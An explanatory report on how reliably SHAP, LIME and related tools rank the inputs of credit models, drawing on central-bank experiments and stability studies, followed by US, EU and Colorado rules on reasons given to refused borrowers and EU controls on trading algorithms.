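Bank of England staff tested four common explanation tools on data for which they had set the right answer in advance. The PRA relied on the results when it warned banks about SHAP and LIME. The tools ranked inputs well when the inputs were unrelated to each other and badly when they were correlated. It is less clear how much of the error came from the tools and how much from the models they were explaining.

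### How SHAP divides the credit

The game-theory rule behind SHAP is a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The model's inputs take the place of the players and share the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the amount by which that average moves when input i becomes known too.

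The first bracket is a weight. If an applicant's inputs are revealed one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i. Income, debt and age, for example, can come in six orders. When i is income, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, because income comes first in two of the six. The set containing just debt has a weight of 1/6, because income comes second, right after debt, in only one. An input's credit is thus the average effect of revealing it across all the orders, and the credits add up to the gap SHAP is explaining.

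With 50 inputs, the formula has 2⁴⁹ terms for each input, or about 560 trillion. Tree models have exact shortcuts, but general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the sum from a sample.

The definition also does not specify how to replace missing inputs. A model cannot run without all its inputs, so to calculate v(S) the software fills in the missing ones with values from other cases. Interventional SHAP draws these values without regard to the known inputs, while conditional SHAP draws only values that would be typical given the known inputs. If an applicant is known to earn €20,000 a year, interventional SHAP may fill in a €900,000 mortgage, but conditional SHAP almost never will.

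### One model, two explanations

Suppose a model predicts 2·x1 and never uses x2. Both inputs are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In the case to be explained, both inputs equal 1.

| Known inputs | Average prediction, absent input drawn independently | Average prediction, absent input drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
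| x1 only | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only when x2 alone is known. With a correlation of 0.9, cases in which x2 is 1 have an average x1 of 0.9, so their average prediction is 1.8. With two inputs, there are two possible orders and each has a weight of one half:

- Interventional SHAP gives x1 a credit of ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 0) = 2, and x2 a credit of ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0.
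- Conditional SHAP gives x1 a credit of ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 1.8) = 1.1, and x2 a credit of ½ × (1.8 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0.9.

Both credits for x2 describe the model accurately, but they measure different things. The interventional credit is 0 because the model ignores x2, so changing x2 while leaving x1 alone doesn't change the prediction. The conditional credit is 0.9 because someone who learns only x2 can still predict the model's output quite well.

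Which one a person needs depends on what they want to do. Suppose x1 is income and x2 is rent. A refused applicant who moves somewhere with a different rent will get the same decision, so a letter that gave rent as the reason would mislead them. Suppose instead that x2 is a marker of ethnicity that the bank has deliberately left out of the model. Interventional SHAP always gives it a value of zero. Conditional SHAP would show that the predictions are closely correlated with ethnicity, though it would not prove that the bank had used it.

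Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two goals in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and tried both versions on real data. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, then reset each applicant's inputs to their averages one by one, starting with the input that SHAP had given the most credit. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional credit is exactly the change from resetting that input to its average.

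In another test they simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did, because a model that uses only one gene from a correlated group gives no weight to the others, even if one of those is the real cause. A bank explaining its own model will usually want the interventional version, while a researcher studying why people default may prefer the conditional one.

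*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out a weakness in each version. The conditional version requires another model of how the inputs relate to each other, while the interventional version evaluates the model on cases unlike any in its data. In the example, independent draws make x2 negative half the time, but x2 is negative in only about 2% of real cases where x1 is 1.

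This does no harm with the model 2·x1, which ignores x2, but a complex model could output anything for such inputs. In earlier work for the Bank of England on 6 million UK mortgages, Jung and Bracke noted that a linear model given an interest rate of 10%, which the data never contained, continues along its line. A machine learning model has no line to extend, so nobody can know its output without testing it.

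### LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance

LIME fits its simple model to altered copies of a case, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For the model 2·x1, it would find a coefficient of 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. For a curved model, the coefficients also depend on how close the analyst decides a copy must be to count as near.

In partial dependence plots of the same model, the average prediction rises with a constant slope of 2 as x1 increases and stays flat as x2 varies. An analyst can rank inputs by how far their plots rise or fall.

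Permutation importance measures how much accuracy is lost when an input is shuffled among the cases, so it needs the actual outcomes as well. If the outcome is 2·x1 plus some noise, shuffling x1 raises the average squared error by 8, and shuffling x2 leaves it unchanged. An input that moves predictions a lot without improving them gets a low score.

All three tools, like interventional SHAP, combine values whether or not they occur together in reality. For example, shuffling loan amounts among applicants but leaving the monthly repayments unchanged will create borrowers who repay, say, a €200,000 loan at €50 a month.

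### The experiment

Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank of England's model review division, published *Explainability in machine learning* in June 2026 on a blog where Bank staff write in their own name. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in the first dataset and correlated in the second. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median of about 0.20 (ignoring sign), and a smaller number of pairs were strongly correlated, a pattern Cickovic and Serafino consider typical of credit and economic data.

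In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so the size of each weight gave the true ranking. The Bank staff fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, then applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to all four models. They compared each tool's ranking with the true one and repeated the exercise 500 times.

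They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For the ten most important inputs, the results were as follows:

| | Independent inputs | Correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical agreement with the true ranking | Close to 1 | Medians mostly between 0.3 and 0.8 |
| Variation between repetitions | Small | Large, with some results below 0 |

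Suppose a tool has to rank ten inputs. If it puts the most important one sixth and keeps the others in order, the agreement is 0.82. If it puts the most important one last, the agreement is 0.45, which is still better than a median of 0.3. Cickovic and Serafino report that in many runs one of the three most important inputs fell far down the list or out of the top ten, and that inputs with little or no effect often took its place. A bank has one data set, not 500, so it cannot tell whether its own run is one of the good ones.

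The design's simplicity is a strength. If the tools cannot recover a weighted sum, the easiest rule there is, there is little reason to expect them to do better on real borrowers, where nobody knows the rule. The authors say that even correlations of about 0.20 distort the rankings, but 0.20 is the median, and the few strongly correlated pairs may cause much of the distortion.

### Did the tools fail, or the models?

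Cickovic and Serafino scored the tools against the rule that generated the data. But the tools were explaining fitted models, and a fitted model may have learned a different rule.

If the outcome in the earlier example with two inputs correlated at 0.9 is 2·x1 plus noise, a fitted model might learn 0.9·x1 + 1.1·x2 instead. Since x1 and x2 are nearly always close together, this model captures about 94% of the variation that the true rule produces. Interventional SHAP would correctly show that the model relies slightly more on x2 than on x1. Scored against the true rule, that ranking counts as a failure because x2 plays no part in that rule.

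Complex models make such substitutions easily. A random forest chooses each split from a random selection of the inputs, so it will use x2 whenever x1 is not in that selection.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes this difficulty in general terms. When an explanation disagrees with the rule behind the data, an evaluator cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) likewise defines an explanation's correctness only as faithfulness to the model it explains.

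The true rule in the Bank staff's experiment was linear. If the four tools had been applied directly to that rule, and the inputs all had the same spread, each tool would have ranked them correctly apart from sampling error, however strongly they were correlated. The tools combine input values that would not normally occur together, but this is harmless when each input's effect adds to the rest. The correlations must therefore have distorted the rankings through the fitted models. A model may have used one input in place of another, in which case the tool described the model accurately. Or the tool may have evaluated the model on unrealistic cases, where its predictions were arbitrary, in which case the tool's method is at fault. The published scores combine both effects.

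*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separated the errors of an explanation method from the errors added by fitting a model. It tested a new method for detecting interactions between inputs, first on known formulas and then on models fitted to data from those formulas. On the formulas, the method found every interaction and no false ones. On the fitted models, between 86% and 91% of the pairs it ranked highest were real interactions. The drop shows roughly how much error the fitting added.

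Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measured true importance from the fitted model itself. They built artificial data from which they could cleanly remove one component, and counted the resulting change in the model's output as that component's importance. Nine widely used tools still showed significant limitations, so the tools clearly have faults of their own. But this standard depends on the choice to remove components one at a time. If a model approves anyone who has either a high salary or a guarantor, removing just one of these from an applicant who has both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant.

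A bank economist who wants to know what drives defaults gets a wrong answer whether the error comes from the model or from the explanation tool. A validator who wants to know how the model behaves is misled only by the part that comes from the tool. For the validator, a list with x2 at the top would be a useful warning that the model relies on a stand-in for x1, which may stop tracking x1 in the next recession. The PRA told banks that the tools are likely to mislead them about how a model behaves, which is plausible but goes further than this experiment can show.

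### The Banco de España study

Alonso and Carbó (2022), of Spain's central bank, reached a more favourable view of SHAP in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*. They generated 250 artificial data sets resembling loan books, each with 50,000 to 150,000 borrowers, 45 to 100 inputs and a default rate of 3% to 7%. To make an input less important, they made its values overlap more between defaulters and other borrowers, added noise, deleted some values or moved some to the wrong borrowers. They then fitted XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree model, and a neural network, and compared the rankings from SHAP and permutation importance with the rankings they had built into the data.

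Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two lists overlap at each depth. In the version that emphasises the top of the list, the ten most important inputs carry about three quarters of the weight. These were the averages:

| | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, emphasis on the top inputs | 0.663 | 0.564 |
| XGBoost, whole list | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| Neural network, emphasis on the top inputs | 0.558 | 0.555 |
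| Neural network, whole list | 0.840 | 0.836 |

SHAP was clearly better for XGBoost, but for the neural network the difference was not statistically significant. The averages also hide some bad results. In one data set shown in detail, SHAP ranked the most important input first, but it ranked the second most important tenth and the third most important fifteenth.

These results do not contradict the Bank staff's experiment, because no two inputs in the Spanish data had a correlation above 0.10 in either direction. Alonso and Carbó say real credit data may well be more correlated, and they expect this to affect the results. Their study therefore supports preferring SHAP to permutation importance for boosted trees with nearly independent inputs, but it offers no evidence that SHAP works on ordinary loan data.

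The blame problem also shows in their figures. XGBoost predicted default better than the neural network in all 250 data sets, and SHAP also scored higher on XGBoost. The authors suggest the two results may be connected. If the network had learned the rule less well, an accurate account of the network would also match the rule less well. Their true ranking is also somewhat arbitrary, since it adds up overlap, noise, missing values and misplaced values as if each did the same harm. A model might handle missing values easily but overlap badly, and SHAP would score lower for reporting that.

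### Tests on real credit data

With real borrowers, nobody knows the true ranking of the inputs, so researchers can only test whether explanations are consistent. Such a test can show that a method is unreliable if its explanation changes from one run to the next, since the different versions can't all be right, but it can't detect an explanation that is wrong in the same way every time.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used data on 30,000 credit card accounts from Taiwan to train 100 XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed. The models predicted default about equally well. SHAP ranked the credit limit first in 96 of them, but it was much less consistent in the middle of the list. One indicator of past repayment took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79. The paper's overall measure of agreement was 0.98 out of 1, but part of that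 comes from inputs that always rank at the bottom because they hardly ever apply. The input that always came last, a payment eight months late in April, applied to two accounts.

Retraining changes the model, so some of that variation may be genuine. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and applicant, each time filling in absent inputs from a different sample of 100 borrowers. In their example, one run attributed a refusal to loan size, existing credit lines and loan length, while another attributed it to savings, current account status and credit history.

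How often the top input changed between runs depended on the data and the model. With one type of neural network, SHAP ranked a different input first in 43% of comparisons between runs on a large US data set. On a small German data set, the usual top input ranked first about 96% of the time. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable than those of borderline ones.

The credits barely changed between runs. When several inputs have almost equal credit, a tiny change is enough to reorder them, so a ranked list makes the result look more definite than it is. A bank could avoid some of the problem by reporting near-ties as ties. It could also average over many runs or use larger samples, but the computing time adds up. One run for 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a specialised processor. They also tried replacing the random sample with a summary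 of typical borrowers. This made the runs agree much better, but the top three inputs then often differed from those that SHAP gave with the full data.

Tests of other tools are also discouraging. On the same German data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on only six of their ten most important inputs. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME's explanations more stable for a random forest (0.79 on the study's index) than for a boosted-tree model (0.64), so a bank cannot assume that a tool that worked on its last model will work on the next. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), both LIME and SHAP fell below the study's stability threshold when they explained a neural network on two financial data sets, and both were left out of the main analysis.

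*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that such disagreement is unavoidable because every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as how to fill in an absent input. It says that anyone who publishes an attribution should state those assumptions. It also notes that people can manipulate explanations while leaving the predictions almost unchanged.

### Grouping inputs and conditional methods

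A bank can reduce the trouble with correlated inputs by explaining them in groups. In the example with x1 and x2, the two versions of SHAP split the credit differently, but both splits add up to 2, so the results match if the bank treats the pair as one group. Cickovic and Serafino suggest groups such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status.

Grouping works best when the inputs in each group are strongly related to each other and only weakly related to the rest. The authors warn that finding such groups among hundreds of overlapping inputs can become a research project in itself. Grouping also discards detail that validators sometimes need. If a group called "stability" contains years in the current job and a recent change of phone number, the group's total credit does not show which of them the model relies on.

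Conditional SHAP takes the correlations into account, but it needs an estimate of how all the inputs vary together. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs, and pairwise correlations are enough only if the data follow a mathematically convenient distribution. Causal SHAP needs a diagram of which inputs cause which, and few banks have one. Cickovic and Serafino consider both methods too demanding and fragile for routine use.

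Even a perfect conditional method would not necessarily have done better in their experiment. Such a method gave x2 a credit of 0.9 for a model that ignores x2. It is designed to assign credit this way, but doing so would lower its score when its results are compared with the weights in the true rule.

### What-if tests

Cickovic and Serafino would rather see banks examine how a model's output changes under structured variations of its inputs. This is the kind of behavioural evidence that FINMA accepts in Switzerland. It avoids the problem of dividing credit, because nobody has to divide anything. In the example, the bank would report three facts:

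| Change | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| x1 rises by 1, x2 stays the same | +2 |
| x2 rises by 1, x1 stays the same | 0 |
| x2 rises by 1, x1 rises by the usual 0.9 | +1.8 |

Both versions of SHAP draw on the same facts, but here the reader can see what each number measures. Inputs that move together in practice should also move together in at least some of the tests. For example, a validator who tests a larger loan should also raise the monthly repayment, because otherwise the test will cover borrowers who do not exist.

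What-if tests can also check an explanation. If SHAP ranks debt as the main reason for an applicant's high score, the bank can set that applicant's debt to the average and see whether the score falls more than when other inputs are set to their averages. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the LendingClub loans. The check takes little computation but is imperfect, because when two inputs have the same effect, changing only one may barely move the score.

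These tests don't rank inputs for the whole model, and they can't replace an understanding of how inputs interact. In a model of medical insurance costs, Oh found that the interaction part of smoking's effect changed sign at a body mass index of 30. A tester who chose only people below that index would have missed the change.

### Models simple enough to read

For important decisions, a bank can avoid the explanation tools by using a model that people can read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the international body of insurance supervisors suggests insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools have limitations. With a small logistic regression, the validator sees the actual weights, and rerunning an explanation doesn't change them.

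Correlated inputs cause problems for readable models too. In a linear regression on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of the weights are about 2.3 times as large as they would be if the inputs were uncorrelated, and in a small data set one weight can come out with the wrong sign. But anyone can see that sign and ask about it. The weights also describe only how the model behaves, so a large weight on rent does not prove that high rent causes default.

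Readable models may predict only slightly less well than complex ones, which would weaken the usual objection to them. In the invented example, the gap between the regression and the boosted trees was small once the developers had improved the regression. Jung and Bracke found that a simple and a complex model of their mortgage data had largely the same main drivers, with a few exceptions such as the interest rate. They used an attribution method to identify those drivers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

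A bank that chooses a complex model can still use a readable one to test its explanation tools. Akhavan Rahnama favours this approach because it largely avoids the blame problem. In a logistic regression, each input's contribution to the score (on the log-odds scale) is its weight times its value, so the bank knows the right answer for every applicant, and that answer comes from the model rather than from an assumed rule. The bank can run SHAP or LIME on its old regression, using its own borrowers' data with all its real correlations, and count how often the tool ranks the right inputs highest. It should not rely on a tool that fails this test. A tool that passes may still fail on boosted trees, because a regression has none of the jumps and interactions that make those models hard to explain.

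## The reasons a lender must give a refused borrower

A validator who distrusts an explanation can run more tests, but a refused borrower usually has only the lender's letter. US law requires lenders to tell the borrower the main reasons for a refusal. EU law requires a company that automates such a decision to explain how it used the borrower's data.

### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also required lenders to give reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes. A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a limit. It must report its decision on a complete application within 30 days. The notice either states the reasons or tells the applicant how to get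 them.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones, so a lender cannot simply write that the applicant's score was too low. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that relies on a credit score may cite only factors that the model scored. It must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would find it odd, such as the age of their car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but doubts that more than four would help.

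The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that three months was too short. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit report. The lender must then name the company that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, with up to four or five factors that lowered the score. The CFPB warns that this list does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal, because it explains only the score. An applicant can therefore receive two different lists of factors that are both correct.

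### Two circulars on algorithms, both withdrawn

The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use models for credit decisions if the models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote adds that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations such as SHAP must be able to check that those explanations are accurate, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for less interpretable models.

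The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), first released in September 2023, concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons. Lenders had been ticking the nearest one. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) summarizes the CFPB's answer on whether lenders using AI can rely on the checklist: "in many circumstances, no". For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shop could not give only "purchasing history" as the reason.

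The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms. The notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the agency had apparently not replaced either circular by early December 2026.

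The duty to give reasons still stands. Most of the 2022 circular restated Regulation B and its commentary, and neither the regulation nor the commentary contains an exception for opaque models. A lender that cannot identify its principal reasons violates the regulation with or without the circular. The 2023 circular added more because it gave examples of how specific the reasons must be, which lenders can reasonably disagree about. Lenders no longer have those examples from the agency.

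The change in enforcement may matter more. In the same notice, the CFPB said it was reducing enforcement to what the statutes require and noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

### One refusal, two lists of reasons

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 200 points on this invented scorecard. The "just approved" applicants are those who scored 200 or slightly more.

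| Factor and points | Applicant | Her points | Average, just approved | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: 1 per $1,000 a year | $38,000 | 38 | 42 | 58 |
| Debt payments: 70, minus the percentage of income they take | 40% | 30 | 45 | 48 |
| Missed payments in the past two years: 70, minus 10 for each | 2 | 50 | 48 | 62 |
| Credit history: 2 per year, up to 50 | 11 years | 22 | 36 | 38 |
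| Time in current job: 10 per year, up to 50 | 3 years | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | | 170 | 203 | 240 |

She is 30 points short. To find the principal reasons, the lender looks for the factors on which she falls furthest below an average. The CFPB accepts either average in the table, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. Lenders usually store the reasons as numbered reason codes, each with a standard phrase that the software prints in the letter.

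| Rank | Compared with the just approved | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt payments (15 below) | Income (20 below) |
| 2 | Credit history (14 below) | Debt payments (18 below) |
| 3 | Income (4 below) | Credit history (16 below) |
| 4 | Time in job (2 below) | Missed payments (12 below) |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces debt payments and credit history, and the second produces income and debt payments. If it gives four, only the second method includes missed payments, even though the borrower did slightly better on that factor than people who got a loan.

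The two methods give different lists because one compares her with people who barely passed and the other with a typical applicant. An inaccurate tool isn't the cause, since anyone can check the points by hand. Interventional SHAP requires the same choice of comparison group. On this scorecard, it would reproduce the first list if the lender filled in missing inputs from people who barely passed, and the second if the lender filled them in from all applicants. With boosted trees, correlated inputs can cause further disagreement.

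The comparison with people who barely passed seems more useful to a borrower who wants to know why she was refused. But Regulation B lets lenders choose either comparison, and a lender might prefer the one whose list of reasons provokes fewer complaints.

### "Had your income been $55,500"

Neither list tells the applicant how much would have to change. A counterfactual does, provided the lender works it out carefully. If it raises her income and leaves the other entries alone, she needs 30 more points and therefore $68,000. But debt payments of 40% on that income would be $27,200 a year, and she pays only $15,200. If those payments stay the same, their share of her income falls as she earns more, and she passes at about $55,500:

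55.5 + (70 − 27.4) + 50 + 22 + 30 = 200.1

Other single changes give mixed results:

| Change | New total | Approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments of $315 a month instead of $1,267 | 200 | Yes |
| No missed payments | 190 | No |
| Credit history of 25 years or more | 198 | No |

Credit history was a principal reason on the first list, but even the maximum points for it would not have got her the loan. She can lengthen her history only by waiting, though waiting would work here. If she pays on time for two years and nothing else changes, she gains 20 points for missed payments, 20 for time in her job and 4 for credit history, and passes with 214. A lender that searches for the smallest change to a single input would never tell her this. A counterfactual also describes only the current model, and the lender might replace the scorecard before the two years are up.

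Counterfactuals are also good at exposing errors. Suppose she really earns $58,000 and an employee typed $38,000. With the right figure, she would have had about 204 points and got the loan. The first method's two reasons might not prompt her to check her income. The second method's reasons would include income, but the lender need not disclose the figure it used. A letter telling her that she would have passed with an income of $55,500 instead of $38,000 would reveal the mistake at once.

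US law does not require any of this, though a lender is free to add a counterfactual to its notice.

### What a company in the EU must disclose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company fully automate a decision that significantly affects someone only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

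Credit agencies once had an easy way around these rules. When a bank refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA could argue that the bank had made the decision, while the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in case C-634/21. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The ruling may still not cover a bank that treats the score as one consideration among many, and an outsider will find it hard to tell how much weight the bank gave it.

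The SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much the agency must tell people. That question came up in case C-203/22, about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had ruled in a final decision that the company failed to give her meaningful information, but she needed a second set of proceedings to enforce it.

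In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. The sentence about $55,500 does this, so a method that US law leaves optional could satisfy a European court.

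### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its calculation was a trade secret. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, an Austrian law generally removed the right of access whenever an answer would endanger a business secret. The Court ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance. The company has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the applicant's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy in each case. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed hearing, in which the judge can see the secret but the applicant cannot.

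This compromise is sensible because the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy, but it is slow for someone who wants a phone. Counterfactuals can reduce the conflict, because each discloses a single point at which the decision changes. A rival who collected thousands of them could still reconstruct much of a simple scorecard.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk uses such as credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's restriction, it also covers decisions that a loan officer makes based on a model's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

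Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a refused applicant could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter, so the later date is safer to plan for.

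### Getting a person to look again

An applicant who finds a mistake needs someone with the power to correct it. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027, provides for this. A firm that uses an automated system in a refusal must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then ask which kinds of data the system used and where they came from, correct errors and request a human review.

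The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, know the principal factors behind the output and have authority to overturn the decision. They may not simply default to the output. An explanation is therefore useful to the reviewer as well as the applicant, because an output such as "170, refuse" does not show which factors led to it.

In the example, the applicant could demand that the lender correct the $38,000 but not the 170 points it calculated from that figure, because the law excludes scores and predictions from the right to correction. She would also need the review, which the firm owes her only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has now adopted rules on when a firm can decline to give one. Firms can also withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so.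 Unlike the EU Court's ruling, the disclosure provisions do not require them to submit the disputed information to an authority or court first.

A lender must send a separate notice for Colorado unless its federal notice also meets the state's requirements. A notice that lists only "income" and "debt payments" would not meet them.

### Accurate reasons and unequal treatment

In November 2019 a software developer, David Heinemeier Hansson, complained that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card. Goldman could give lawful reasons, such as differences in income, debt and credit history, for the individual decisions that people had complained about. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records.

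Those reasons could not show whether the bank treated women worse as a group. To find out, the department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

An invented example shows why the department needed both kinds of evidence. A lender receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and refuses everyone who has been in their job for less than two years. It refuses 270 of the women and 150 of the men. All 420 receive the same accurate reason, "time in current job", and none of them can tell from it that the lender refused women 1.8 times as often as men.

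An analyst can also miss the problem in the statistics by comparing women only with men who have been in their jobs equally long. The gap then disappears, because the rule treats them identically. The analyst still has to ask whether time in a job predicts default well enough to justify the gap, and whether another factor would predict it as well with a smaller one.

US lawyers call this the effects test, or disparate impact. The CFPB removed it from Regulation B effective 21 July 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the change, according to Hosie, Johnson and Yarows (2026), in *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month*. They think lenders may now face claims only where there is evidence of intentional bias. NCLC, a consumer law group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the agency overturned 50 years of consistent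 interpretation. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact, because private plaintiffs may still try to bring such claims under the Act itself. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October to overturn the change.

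Without the effects test, federal enforcement under Regulation B depends more on evidence of intent, which a list of reasons rarely provides. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. A lender could truthfully give "rental history" as its reason and still be using it as a proxy for ethnicity.

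### Who is enforcing these rights

The CFPB has apparently brought no case in 2025 or 2026 over the reasons a lender drew from a machine learning model. States have been more active. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student lender, for $2.5 million over allegations that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The allegations also covered its notices to refused applicants.

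In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. The company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit records, and had not adequately explained why when they asked.

An authority can prove from the correspondence alone that a company gave no proper answer, but it needs access to the model to catch a lender that gives plausible but wrong reasons. It could then run what-if tests on a sample of refusal letters, changing only the factors that the lender named. In the scorecard example, raising the two factors named by the first method to the averages for applicants who were only just approved brings the applicant to 199 points, one short of a loan. Setting the two factors named by the second method to the averages for all applicants brings her to 208, which is enough for approval.

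## Trading algorithms: testing, limits and shutdown

Because trading algorithms act so quickly, markets supervisors mainly regulate what the algorithms can do. Firms have to test an algorithm, limit its orders, monitor its trading and be able to stop it, but they seldom have to explain why it placed a particular order. A US lender has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision, whereas a trading algorithm can send thousands of orders in a second, and a faulty one can lose millions before anyone can find out why.

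### The EU standard

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, binds investment firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national markets supervisors. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats RTS 6 as still in force and adds non-binding advice.

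The rules apply when software sets any detail of an order, such as its price, size or timing, other than where it is sent. They therefore cover a short script that splits a large order into pieces, but not a neural network that only suggests trades to a person, unless an algorithm then carries them out.

Before using an algorithm or changing it substantially, a firm must test it away from the live market. The tests must show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off. Someone chosen by senior management then authorises its use. The firm also sets limits in advance on the algorithm's positions, on how many instruments it can trade and on how many exchanges it can use.

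Further limits apply to each order or to repeated ones. The figures below are invented, for a share that trades at €20.

| Control | Limit | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | €19 to €21 | An offer to buy at €200 because of a misplaced decimal point |
| Maximum order value | €200,000 | A €2 million order with one zero too many |
| Maximum order volume | 10,000 shares | An order for 50,000 shares that the software values at only €100,000 because its price data are wrong |
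| Message limit | 100 a second | A loop that sends and cancels the same order |
| Execution throttle | 50 repeats | A strategy that keeps buying after it has reached its target |

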